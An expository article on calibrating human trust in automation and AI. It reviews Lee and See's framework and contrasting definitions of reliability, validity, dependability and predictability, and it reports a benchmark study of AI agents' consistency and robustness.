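# Trust calibration in human-machine teams: reliability, validity, dependability and predictability as grounds for trusting a machine

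## Trust, reliance and calibration: the basic concepts

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. People can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system so much that they did not intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, which undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought.

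Both cases come from the opening of Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review article whose terms later researchers have largely kept. Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which includes autopilots, fire alarms and programs that sort X-rays.

An older definition of trust comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another, on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not that party can monitor or control the other. Vulnerability is central to this definition, since somebody with nothing to lose does not need to trust. The definition covers the willingness to take a risk but not the act of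 taking it. People often behave as if they trusted when they do not. For example, an employee may cooperate with a colleague she thinks dishonest because she knows that a manager would punish the colleague for cheating her.

Mayer and his co-authors defined trust as a willingness, and they had in mind a partner whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. A machine such as a boiler controller hardly meets that condition, and Lee and See dropped it. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. Defining trust as an attitude rather than a willingness also changes what a researcher has to measure.

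### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See distinguished trust from related concepts using a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator supervising an automatic pump forms a belief about it by watching it hold the flow steady all morning. She feels she can leave it alone (attitude), decides to do so while she deals with a problem elsewhere (intention), and walks away with the pump still on automatic (behaviour). Her trust is the attitude, the willingness that Mayer and his co-authors described is the intention, and her reliance is the behaviour.

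Later accounts sometimes overlook this classification. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites Lee and See as allowing trust to be a behaviour, but Lee and See's 2004 article states that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior".

The beliefs at the start of the chain can concern what the machine does, how it works, or why its designers built it, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. A newcomer who has read a clear statement of purpose may trust the machine before seeing it perform. Feelings also affect trust. One operator, whom the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff quoted in her 1988 study of computerised workplaces, used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable once he had to work away from it. He could have felt this way without believing that the new controls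 performed badly.

Reliance can differ from trust for several reasons, of which self-confidence is the best documented. Operators who trust a controller little and themselves a lot tend to take manual control, while those who doubt their own skill tend to use the automatic controller. In a study of a car navigation aid that Lee and See review, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were sure of their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. In another experiment from the same review, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that reproduced their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

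Workload, by contrast, can lead an operator to rely on a machine she only half trusts. If she has four tasks, she may be right to hand one over. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report from the US National Academies, endorses the point that relying on a machine that does a task worse than a person can make sense if it frees the person for something more important. Some operators also run automation that they know lowers performance so they can learn how it behaves and whether to trust it.

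All of these factors affect the operator's intention to use the automation. An operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it may still not have time to engage it, or may set it up incorrectly. An observer who sees only that she used manual control therefore cannot tell whether she distrusted the automation or ran out of time. For the same reason, a questionnaire that records high trust does not establish that anyone used the automation.

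### Misuse and disuse

The usual terms for bad reliance come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can result in poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work alongside it, and can lead to both misuse and disuse.

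False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and when faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose a fault occurs in one check out of every 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of checks without a fault. Over 1,000 checks, it will sound about once for a real fault and about ten times for nothing. Its designers can truthfully call it 99% accurate, yet an operator who ignores it when it sounds will be right about ten times in eleven. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the fault is.

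The operator in this example may trust any single alarm about as much as it deserves, yet her habit of ignoring it could end in disaster. So misuse and disuse, which are behaviours, do not correspond exactly to overtrust and undertrust, which are attitudes. Lee and See write only that overtrust may lead to misuse. They also concede that describing reliance as engaging or disengaging a machine is a simplification, because real systems have many modes and people rely on them by degrees. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and not following it when it is wrong.

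### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis against the machine's capability, which they also label trustworthiness, on the horizontal axis. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal line where the two match. A person above the line overtrusts the machine, because their trust exceeds what it can do, while the trust of a person below the line falls short of the machine's capability.

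Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of a machine's capabilities. "Undertrust" is the safer name for this shortfall. Tielman and colleagues reserve "distrust" for the belief that the other party may not act in one's interest, and the National Academies committee points to evidence that distrust is a separate construct, not simply the low end of the trust scale.

The article adds two properties, resolution and specificity, because being near the diagonal on average is not enough. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When it is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. A ship's officer whose trust has high functional specificity can trust the autopilot to hold a heading but doubt its collision warnings.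 If its functional specificity is low, she has one level of trust for the whole bridge. Temporal specificity is high when her trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment and low when it reflects only long-run changes.

An invented case shows how one of these properties can be present without another. A machine that identifies vessels is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 40% of the time in fog. Its operator's trust, measured as how often she expects the machine to be right, is 65% in clear conditions and 60% in fog.

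The operator's trust has poor resolution. When the fog comes in, the machine's capability falls by 55 percentage points, but her trust falls by only 5. Her trust is therefore poorly calibrated in both conditions. She undertrusts the machine by 30 points in clear weather and overtrusts it by 20 in fog. Averages can hide these errors. If the weather is clear for 40% of her watch, the machine is right 62% of the time overall, and her average trust is also 62%. A researcher who compared only the two averages would wrongly report perfect calibration.

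The same flat trust can lead to misuse or disuse, depending on how accurate the operator thinks she is unaided. Suppose she can identify 70% of vessels unaided in any weather, knows it, and follows whichever source she rates higher. Then she never uses the machine. This is sensible in fog, but it is disuse in clear weather, where ignoring the machine lowers her accuracy by 25 percentage points. If her unaided rate is 50%, she always uses the machine, which is misuse in fog because the machine is then less accurate than she is.

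An operator's trust has poor temporal specificity if it covers the full range of the machine's capability but changes too late. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can account for how trust changes after a fault, with most of the effect coming early and the rest fading exponentially. In its simplest form the equation is dT/dt = (C − T)/τ, where T is trust, C is current capability and τ is a time constant, which they identify with temporal specificity. If τ is twenty minutes and fog comes down when the operator's trust is 95%, her trust is still about 60% twenty minutes later and about 52% after half an hour. If the fog then lifts, her trust is near its lowest just as the machine returns to its best. Lee and See note that such a delay makes reliance unstable.

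These calculations assume that trust and capability are measured on the same scale. They are when trust is expressed as expected accuracy, but most trust questionnaires ask for agreement with statements, and it is far from obvious which point on a seven-point scale corresponds to a machine that is right 95% of the time. Tielman and colleagues list this comparison among the field's open problems. They also use "trust calibration" to mean the process of adjusting trust, whereas Lee and See use it to mean the correspondence between trust and capability. Lee and See's older sense is easier to test, because one can check whether trust corresponds to capability without knowing how it came to do so.

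Good calibration does not guarantee good results either. The National Academies committee cites conflicting findings on whether calibrated trust improves joint performance. It repeats one explanation for the conflict, which is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. If a vessel operator performs as poorly in fog as her machine does, knowing that the machine is poor in fog doesn't help her, because she has nothing better to switch to.

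Confidence calibration is different from trust calibration, though the two are easily confused. Many machines attach a probability to each answer, and a machine's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. This is a property of the machine and holds even if nobody reads the numbers. Suppose the vessel identifier is right 40% of the time in fog. If it displays 40% confidence but its operator expects it to be right 60% of the time, its confidence is calibrated but her trust is not. If it displays 90% but she has learned from experience to discount the display and expects 40%, her trust is calibrated even though the machine's confidence is not. Displaying well-calibrated confidence may well help an operator's resolution, but only if she looks at the display and believes it.

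### When a machine counts as a teammate

A human-machine team requires more than an operator with a piece of equipment. On the definition that Tielman and colleagues adopt, at least one person and one artificial agent work towards a shared goal, each has its own role, and each depends in some way on the other. A surveyor using a laser rangefinder does not form a team with it, because the rangefinder is only a tool. A rescue crew and a drone do form a team when the crew searches one bank of a river and the drone plans and flies its own search of the other, since each needs the other to complete the search.

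The shared goal is the least certain of these conditions. The National Academies committee, writing with military operations in mind, warned against assuming it. Goals can diverge when events move fast, and people may distrust even a machine that performs well, because it acts on more information than they can see. The committee also thought reliance too narrow a measure for teams. It suits a machine with a fixed, narrow task, but in a team, coordination emerges from interaction, and members may need to negotiate goals as they work.

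Researchers disagree about whether "teammate" is an apt word for a machine. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a field moving from the study of human-automation interaction to the study of teams, partly on the theory that people experience autonomous systems differently. Wynne and Lyons, as quoted in *Emerging Scholars' Showcase*, treat "teammate-likeness" as something people perceive in a machine to varying degrees, which leaves open what the machine really is.

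Critics object to calling work with AI "collaboration". *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) argues that collaboration presupposes parties of similar status, and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp distinction between real and faux peers. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, objects on more political grounds that talk of collaboration with AI continues a long history of taking credit from labourers in the Global South, and argues that "tool" would be more accurate and fairer. The debate continued in a set of essays, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

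The definition by goal, role and interdependence avoids most of this criticism because it does not claim that the machine is a peer. Lee and See had already accepted that automation lacks intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. It is harder to say how calling a machine a teammate affects people. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) that Lee and See review, participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust was more closely tied to the decision to delegate when participants knew they were dealing with automation. When they believed their partner was human, delegation also depended on how they thought others saw them. One explanation is that people feel ultimately responsible for what a machine does but share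 responsibility with a colleague. Calling a machine a teammate is a much weaker manipulation than passing it off as a person, so the word alone may have little effect. Any change in trust that it did cause would not reflect a change in what the machine can do.

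## What reliable, valid, dependable and predictable mean

A person's trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, so checking that calibration requires first describing the machine. The usual words for this are "reliable", "valid", "dependable" and "predictable", but engineers, psychologists and standards bodies use them in different senses.

### Reliability

*AI RMF 1.0*, a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for managing the risks of AI systems, takes its definition of reliability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. An item is reliable if it works "as required, without failure", for a stated period and under stated conditions. A bilge pump may run for 100 hours in clean water but fail within an hour in mud, so an operator can't say whether it is reliable without specifying both the period and the conditions.

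Engineers quantify reliability as R(t), the probability that a machine runs for time t without failing. The simplest model assumes that a working machine is equally likely to fail in any hour, however old it is. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives the formula for this case as R(t) = exp(−λt), where λ is the failure rate and 1/λ is the mean time to failure. For repairable equipment, 1/λ is usually called the mean time between failures (MTBF), so R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF). With an MTBF of 1,000 hours and a mission of 100 hours, R is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, so roughly one mission in ten will include a failure.

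If the failure rate is constant, only about 37% of machines with an MTBF of 1,000 hours run that long without failing, and half have failed by 693 hours. A machine that has run for 900 hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next 100 hours as a new one is in its first 100. That record may help an operator estimate the failure rate, but it does not lower the rate. The constant-rate model suits the long middle of a machine's life, after early defects have shown up and before parts wear out. Outside that period, NIST suggests approximating the changing failure rate with a separate constant rate for each week or month.

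Many decision aids fail by giving a wrong answer rather than by stopping, so it makes more sense to measure their reliability per case than per hour. If an aid is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets ten cases in a row right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An operator who hears "90% accurate" and expects no errors in ten cases will usually be wrong.

Psychologists and statisticians use "reliability" in a different sense, calling a measure reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. Lee and See report figures for the psychologist Julian Rotter's questionnaire on people's general tendency to trust others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its internal consistency (how well its items agree with one another) was 0.76, and its test-retest reliability over seven months was 0.56. Neither figure shows whether the questionnaire measures trust. Similarly,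 an echo sounder that always reads two metres too deep is perfectly repeatable but inaccurate.

### Validity

For machines, NIST defines validation, which is the process of establishing validity. It means confirming with objective evidence that the requirements "for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". This wording comes from ISO 9000, a vocabulary for quality management, while the definition of reliability comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723. (NIST's text describes the two as coming from the same standard, but its own citations differ.)

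Validity is defined for a specific use, so no machine is valid in general. A program that identifies cargo ships may be valid for counting traffic but not for avoiding collisions, which also requires detecting small boats.

NIST treats accuracy and robustness as contributing to validity. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, and NIST wants developers to measure it on test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. It also wants evidence of external validity, meaning that the accuracy carries over beyond the training conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including initially unanticipated uses. The two can conflict. For example, tuning a program to the traffic of one harbour may make it more accurate there but less accurate elsewhere.

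A measure, by contrast, is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A trust questionnaire is not valid if people's answers reflect only how much they like the machine's voice. Testing a machine involves both this sense and the engineering sense, because a high score is good evidence that the machine is valid for its job only if the test is a valid measure of how well the machine does that job.

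### Dependability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". All real systems fail sometimes, so it adds a second definition, under which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Someone therefore has to decide what is acceptable before anyone can call a system dependable by this definition.

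Dependability in this scheme has five main attributes:

- availability, which is readiness for correct service
- reliability, which is continuity of correct service
- safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, which is the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, which is the ability to undergo modifications and repairs.

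A machine can do well on one attribute and badly on another. Suppose two radars each run for 1,000 hours on average between failures, and so are equally reliable over a 100-hour voyage. If one takes an hour to repair and the other takes 100 hours, the first is available 99.9% of the time and the second about 91%.

Avižienis and colleagues also separate faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a programming mistake, can lie dormant until some input activates it. It then produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. The error becomes a failure only if it reaches the service that the user receives, and many errors never do. An operator sees only the failures, so a system with no recorded failures may still contain dormant faults. In large and complex software, most of the faults that survive development are elusive, because activating them takes a rare combination of internal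 conditions and outside requests.

Their definition of failure includes breakdowns and also cases where a service follows its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Much of what NIST would call a lack of validity therefore counts as a failure of dependability under their definition.

They define trust as "accepted dependence". One system depends on another to the extent that the other's dependability affects its own. The acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling if there is no alternative. They suggest measuring trust by how far a system lacks any means of tolerating the other's failures. Suppose a shipowner removes the paper charts and the captain has to sail by the electronic ones. By this measure, the captain trusts the electronic charts completely, however he feels about them. In Lee and See's terms, he relies on them but may not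 trust them at all.

### Predictability

Predictability is how well a user can anticipate what a machine will do, including when it will fail. It depends on the user as well as the machine. An autopilot that disengages above a certain wind speed is predictable to an officer who knows the limit and can see a wind gauge, but it seems to disengage at random to an officer without a gauge.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define predictability differently. They study AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, and call an agent predictable if it can recognise when it is likely to fail. They measure this by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results, so their predictability is close to confidence calibration. An agent could do well on this measure and still surprise a user who never looks at its stated confidence.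 A user who has learned which conditions cause trouble can anticipate failures without a confidence display.

### How the criteria come apart

Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. The difference can be large. In an invented example, a shipboard aid names the type of each vessel the ship meets and is right about 900 out of 1,000. The officer who uses it would be right 80% of the time on her own.

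Suppose the ship meets 100 of these vessels in fog, and the aid gets all 100 wrong and every other vessel right. An officer who knows this can follow the aid in clear weather and take over in fog. She gets 80 of the 100 foggy cases right, so 20 errors remain.

If the aid's 100 errors fall at random instead, she cannot tell which cases to take over, so her best option is to follow the aid every time and accept all 100 errors. If she took over 100 cases at random, she would remove about 10 of the aid's errors and add 20 of her own, for a total of 110. An aid with random errors would have to be right 98% of the time to match the officer's results with the aid that fails only in fog.

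The benefit shrinks if fog predicts the errors less well. If the 100 errors fall among 300 foggy cases, taking over in fog leaves 60 errors. If they fall among 500, the aid is right 80% of the time in fog, the same as the officer, so she gains nothing by taking over. She also gains nothing if she hasn't noticed that the errors occur in fog. She could manage random errors if the aid displayed low confidence in exactly the cases it got wrong.

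An aid can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a collision warning is meant to detect vessels on a collision course but actually detects vessels that are close. It runs without interruption and always gives the same answer to the same scene. In the open bay where its makers tested it, it was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, because most close vessels were on collision courses and most distant ones were not. In a narrow channel, where ships pass each other closely and safely all day, it sounds almost constantly.

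If this warning was required to warn of collisions, it was unreliable as well as invalid, because it did not perform "as required". But it met its requirement perfectly if that requirement was a written specification for a proximity detector. People who call a system reliable but not valid usually mean by "reliable" that it meets its written specification or that its results are repeatable.

Tests under normal conditions can also miss a lack of dependability. Suppose another aid, which reports whether a vessel is present, gets 900 cases in 1,000 right as long as its radar feed works. Spray then cuts off the feed for 50 cases, and the display keeps showing clear water with no warning. Vessels are present in 30 of those cases, and the aid misses them all. The officer has no reason to intervene because the display looks normal. If the aid had blanked its screen when it lost the feed, she would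 have judged all 50 cases herself and made about 10 errors. Both designs would get the same score in a test with a working feed.

Robert Hoffman and colleagues, in a 2013 essay on trust in automation, list reliability, validity, utility, robustness and false-alarm rate as properties that affect trust in a machine. The false-alarm rate matters because 100 errors could all be false alarms or all be missed vessels, and these require different responses from the officer. Utility is whether the machine is worth using. A collision warning that is right 98% of the time but takes five minutes to compute is useless when the other ship is three minutes away.

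### What psychologists took from human relationships

In psychology, *Trust in Close Relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) identifies three components of trust between partners. Predictability concerns how consistent the partner's specific behaviours have been. Dependability concerns the qualities of character that justify confidence in the partner when there is a risk of getting hurt. Faith is confidence that the partner will continue to be caring, which past behaviour cannot guarantee.

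They also proposed that the components develop in this order. For example, a woman notices that her partner always phones when he is going to be late, and concludes that he is considerate. Years later she takes it for granted that he would look after her if she became seriously ill, though he has never had to do anything like it.

Their evidence came from a survey of established couples, in which the three components appeared distinct. The sample was small by today's standards, but *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships*, a dissertation with 605 participants, found the same three factors. Adding a second questionnaire produced a fourth factor, labelled "Benevolence". Surveys like these are good evidence that people's answers fall into separate groups, but weaker evidence that couples pass through the stages in order.

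The sociologist Bernard Barber (1983) divided trust by what people expect of each other. One expectation is competence, which Lee and See quote as "technically competent role performance". Another is fiduciary responsibility, the expectation that people with a duty towards us will put our interests above their own. A patient may be sure a surgeon can perform an operation well and still suspect the surgeon of recommending it for the money. Barber also included a more general expectation that the natural and moral order will persist.

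Bonnie Muir combined the two theories in 1987 and applied them to machines. She took from Barber an account of what operators expect of a machine, and from Rempel and his co-authors an account of how those expectations change with experience. In her theory, operators first judge a machine by whether its behaviour is predictable, then come to regard it as dependable, and finally have faith in it in situations they have never seen. Muir and Neville Moray later tested the theory on a simulated plant.

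Competence is easy to transfer from people to machines. Responsibility is harder, because a pump controller has no duties to anyone. The natural solution is to attribute the responsibility to the people who designed it, and this is close to what Lee and Moray did in 1992 when they proposed performance, process and purpose as the bases of trust in automation. Lee and See adopted these three terms for what a machine does, how it works and why its designers built it, and they sorted many older theories under them, including the following:

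| Theory | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber (1983) | Competence | Persistence | Fiduciary responsibility |
| Rempel and colleagues | Reliability | Dependability | Faith |
| Zuboff (1988) | Trial-and-error experience | Understanding | Leap of faith |
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |

People also draw inferences from one basis for trust to another. An operator may guess how a controller works after watching it for a week, or guess how it will perform after reading how it works. Lee and See argue that trust suffers when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator observes, and that trust with several bases can be quite stable, while trust with only one can be volatile. This would help explain why some studies find trust in automation robust and others find it fragile.

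### Conflicting vocabularies

In their text, Lee and See call the first stage of Rempel et al.'s theory "predictability", but in their table they call it "reliability". The two terms are not interchangeable, because the vessel aid with random errors has a steady error rate, yet nobody can predict which cases it will get wrong. Lee and See also place predictability under performance in the text, but in the table they put Jennings's (1967) "predictability" under process. A researcher could therefore cite them for putting a questionnaire item about predictability under either heading.

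"Dependability" varies even more in meaning. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a property that a system has whether or not anyone notices, whereas for Rempel and colleagues it is something one person attributes to another, perhaps mistakenly. Lee and See describe this psychological kind of dependability as consistency of behaviour, which brings it closer to what engineers call reliability.

The engineering sources also differ on which term includes which. Avižienis and colleagues treat reliability as one attribute of dependability, on the same level as safety. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as the general term and divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They cite the 2004 taxonomy to support the view that reliability has several dimensions, although that taxonomy attributes the dimensions to dependability. NIST treats robustness as contributing to validity,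 Rabanser and colleagues treat it as part of reliability, and Avižienis and colleagues define it as dependability in the face of external faults.

NIST acknowledges that its framework's account of trustworthiness does not align exactly with that of the standard ISO/IEC 5339. NIST's characteristics describe a system together with the people and organisations around it, whereas ISO/IEC 5339 treats the comparable characteristics as belonging to the application.

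What it means for a machine to become more reliable therefore depends on the definition. Under the ISO definition, it must fail less. Under the scheme of Rabanser and colleagues, an agent can become more reliable without making fewer mistakes, because stating its confidence more accurately raises its score. This helps users who read the stated confidence and act on it, but not those who expect fewer mistakes.

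### Whether good performance is enough

Heather Roff and David Danks argued in 2018 that trust in autonomous weapons requires more than good performance. They accepted that trust based only on predictability and reliability suits ordinary artefacts. But a truly autonomous weapon will meet situations in war that its makers could not test, so it will not be predictable enough for this kind of trust. Soldiers would need the deeper trust they have in one another, which rests on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks concluded that existing ways of buying weapons and training soldiers did not let soldiers develop this trust.

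They are right that a performance record does not cover every situation. An officer can trust a colleague in an emergency new to both of them because she knows what he cares about and can work out what he will try to do. A test score does not give her that kind of knowledge. Lee and See likewise report that, in research on couples, trust based on a partner's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance.

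Knowing a machine's purpose helps only if the machine carries it out. The makers of the collision warning wanted to prevent collisions, but an officer who trusted it for that reason would have been badly misled in the narrow channel. She also needed to know its process, which was to respond to closeness. Less fragile trust is not always better either, because trust that survives a machine's failures is overtrust if the machine has become worse.

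Purpose matters more directly when a machine performs well for somebody else's benefit. Suppose a route planner always finds one of the fastest routes but, when several are equally fast, picks the one that goes past its advertisers' shops. It would pass any test of speed. A tester could measure the bias, but would be unlikely to look for it without knowing how the company makes its money. Performance criteria are therefore enough when the tests cover the conditions of use and the requirements include everything the user cares about. Tests of autonomous weapons don't meet the first condition, and the route planner's speed requirement doesn't meet the second.

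### Trust and mere reliance

Some philosophers deny that people can trust machines at all. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from reliance because trust leaves a person open to betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were only relying on his habits. Mark Ryan argued similarly in 2020 that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it in the full sense, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.

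Other accounts require less. The analysis *Trust* requires both parties to be agents, but not moral agents. Each need only be able to act, or fail to act, independently, even if not intentionally. An autonomous ship might meet this condition, but an echo sounder would not.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, reply with evidence about what people do. Lee and See point to laboratory and field studies in which trust in automation could be measured and helped explain who used the automation. They also cite research in which people responded socially to computers. For example, people preferred software whose manner resembled their own personality, and dominant users favoured phrases such as "You should definitely do this". Without the concept of trust, researchers would need another name for the attitude that leads one operator to use a controller and another,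 with the same controller and workload, to switch it off.

Part of this dispute is about words. Philosophers such as Baier use "reliance" to mean counting on something to behave in a certain way, which is a state of mind, while human factors researchers use it to mean the user's behaviour. Baier would therefore count much of what these researchers call trust as reliance. Both sides could accept that an officer's expectations of her autopilot may be too high or too low, which is all that calibration requires.

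The remaining disagreement is about which reactions are appropriate. Studies of how people respond to computers can show that some users feel let down by a machine, but not that the machine has wronged them. After an accident, an officer who feels betrayed by the collision warning has a legitimate complaint against the people who built, tested and sold it, not against the machine.

### Decisions without a correct answer

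Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more recent objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They accept that people can trust machines but deny that calibrating this trust should be the general aim. Calibration, they argue, suits what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which the possible states, options and consequences are known or knowable. They think researchers misapply it to large-world problems, in which even the goals may be unclear. In their view, this misuse hinders bidirectional alignment, the process by which people and AI systems adjust to each other.

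In their example, a hiker is at a foggy fork in the trail as a storm approaches. A decision tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter and recommends it. She takes it, but the path has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips and injures her head. The tool was trustworthy about distance and her trust in it was calibrated, but that doesn't establish whether she decided well.

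Benk and Sokol identify several assumptions behind trust calibration that fail in such cases. Calibration requires a fact about whether the machine's output is correct, and often there is none. It also requires a stable standard of comparison, but a person's preferences can change while she is deciding, and the AI may change them. Finally, it treats the options as fixed and reduces the decision to whether to follow the advice. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked somebody with more experience. Following a tool is a form of delegation, which is only one strategy for dealing with uncertainty. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems also to help people choose a strategy and work out their goals and options.

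The hiking example is not decisive, because it can be read as an ordinary failure of validity. The tool's developers built it to find the shorter path, and the hiker needed a safe one. A tool built and tested for safety in storms might have served her well, and she could have calibrated her trust in it. The argument is stronger where nobody could have written the requirement in advance, as when a patient discovers what she values only while choosing between treatments. Benk and Sokol offer reasoning but no experiment, so it remains unclear how many real uses of AI are of this kind.

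They do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, such as naming a vessel's type. Every vessel has a type, and somebody can check it. They want researchers to judge decisions by how people reached them, but they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

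## Evidence from testing the machines

Most tests of AI systems report only accuracy, the share of tasks that a system gets right. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University criticized this in comments on draft guidance from NIST. Accuracy does not show whether a system would get the same task right tomorrow, whether it would cope with a differently worded request, or whether its stated confidence would help a user predict its errors. The researchers designed a study to measure these properties separately.

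### A test of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran as an agent inside a "scaffold", which is software that gives a model instructions and lets it use tools. The agents attempted two sets of tasks:

- GAIA contains 165 questions that call for steps such as browsing the web, reading files or running code. Each has a short answer, which a program checks against a key. People typically get more than 90% of the questions right.
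- τ-bench ("tau-bench") puts the agent in the role of an airline's customer service worker, who talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions, first by having another model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also injected faults such as timeouts into the agents' tool calls, with a probability of 0.2 per call, and changed the format of the data, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After a task, they asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. They used these runs to calculate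 twelve scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is best.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task have the same result. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, it scores (2p − 1)² for that task, and its overall score is the average over all tasks. In five attempts, five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest therefore scores 1, while an agent that succeeds on every task three times in five scores 0.04, though both have an accuracy of 60%.

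An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake, as they explain on the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Even the corrected score tends to be too high with only five runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every attempt should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 because it will sometimes get the same result four or five times by luck.

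On the dashboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which got 16.7% of its tasks right, scored 0.80, higher than ten of the other agents. To score that high, it must have failed mostly the same tasks every time. Such an agent is not much use, but its users could learn which tasks not to give it.

The way a tester counts successes can hide inconsistency. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent. In five tries, it has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of succeeding at least once, but a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding every time. A programmer who can check each attempt and keep a good one needs only one success, while an airline with five customers who all want the same refund needs the agent to succeed every time.

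Toloka, a company that supplies data to AI developers, used the stricter count on its own benchmark of routine office tasks. Its *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best of 18 models solved 52% of tasks on all five runs, and about 60% under the most generous scoring. If that scoring required only one success in five runs, the model had mixed results on about 8% of tasks, so most of its failures were consistent. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that agents need more work, so its figures need independent confirmation.

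Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether agents did a task the same way each time. They compared the mix of actions across runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two sets of proportions differ. They compared the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The mix was fairly stable, with consistency scores from 0.77 to 0.90, but the order was less stable, at 0.58 to 0.78. Such consistency matters most to people who have to check how an agent reached its result.

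Costs varied too. The score for cost and other resources is exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If an agent's costs typically vary by a quarter of their average, it scores 0.78. Most agents' costs became less predictable on harder GAIA tasks.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

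### Robustness

The robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests, it scores 0.9.

Most agents scored close to 1 when the researchers injected faults or changed data formats. Rewording lowered scores more, to between 0.76 and 0.96. The drop was larger on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question may run the wrong series of web searches. In τ-bench the agent has few possible actions, so a small misreading is less likely to change what it does.

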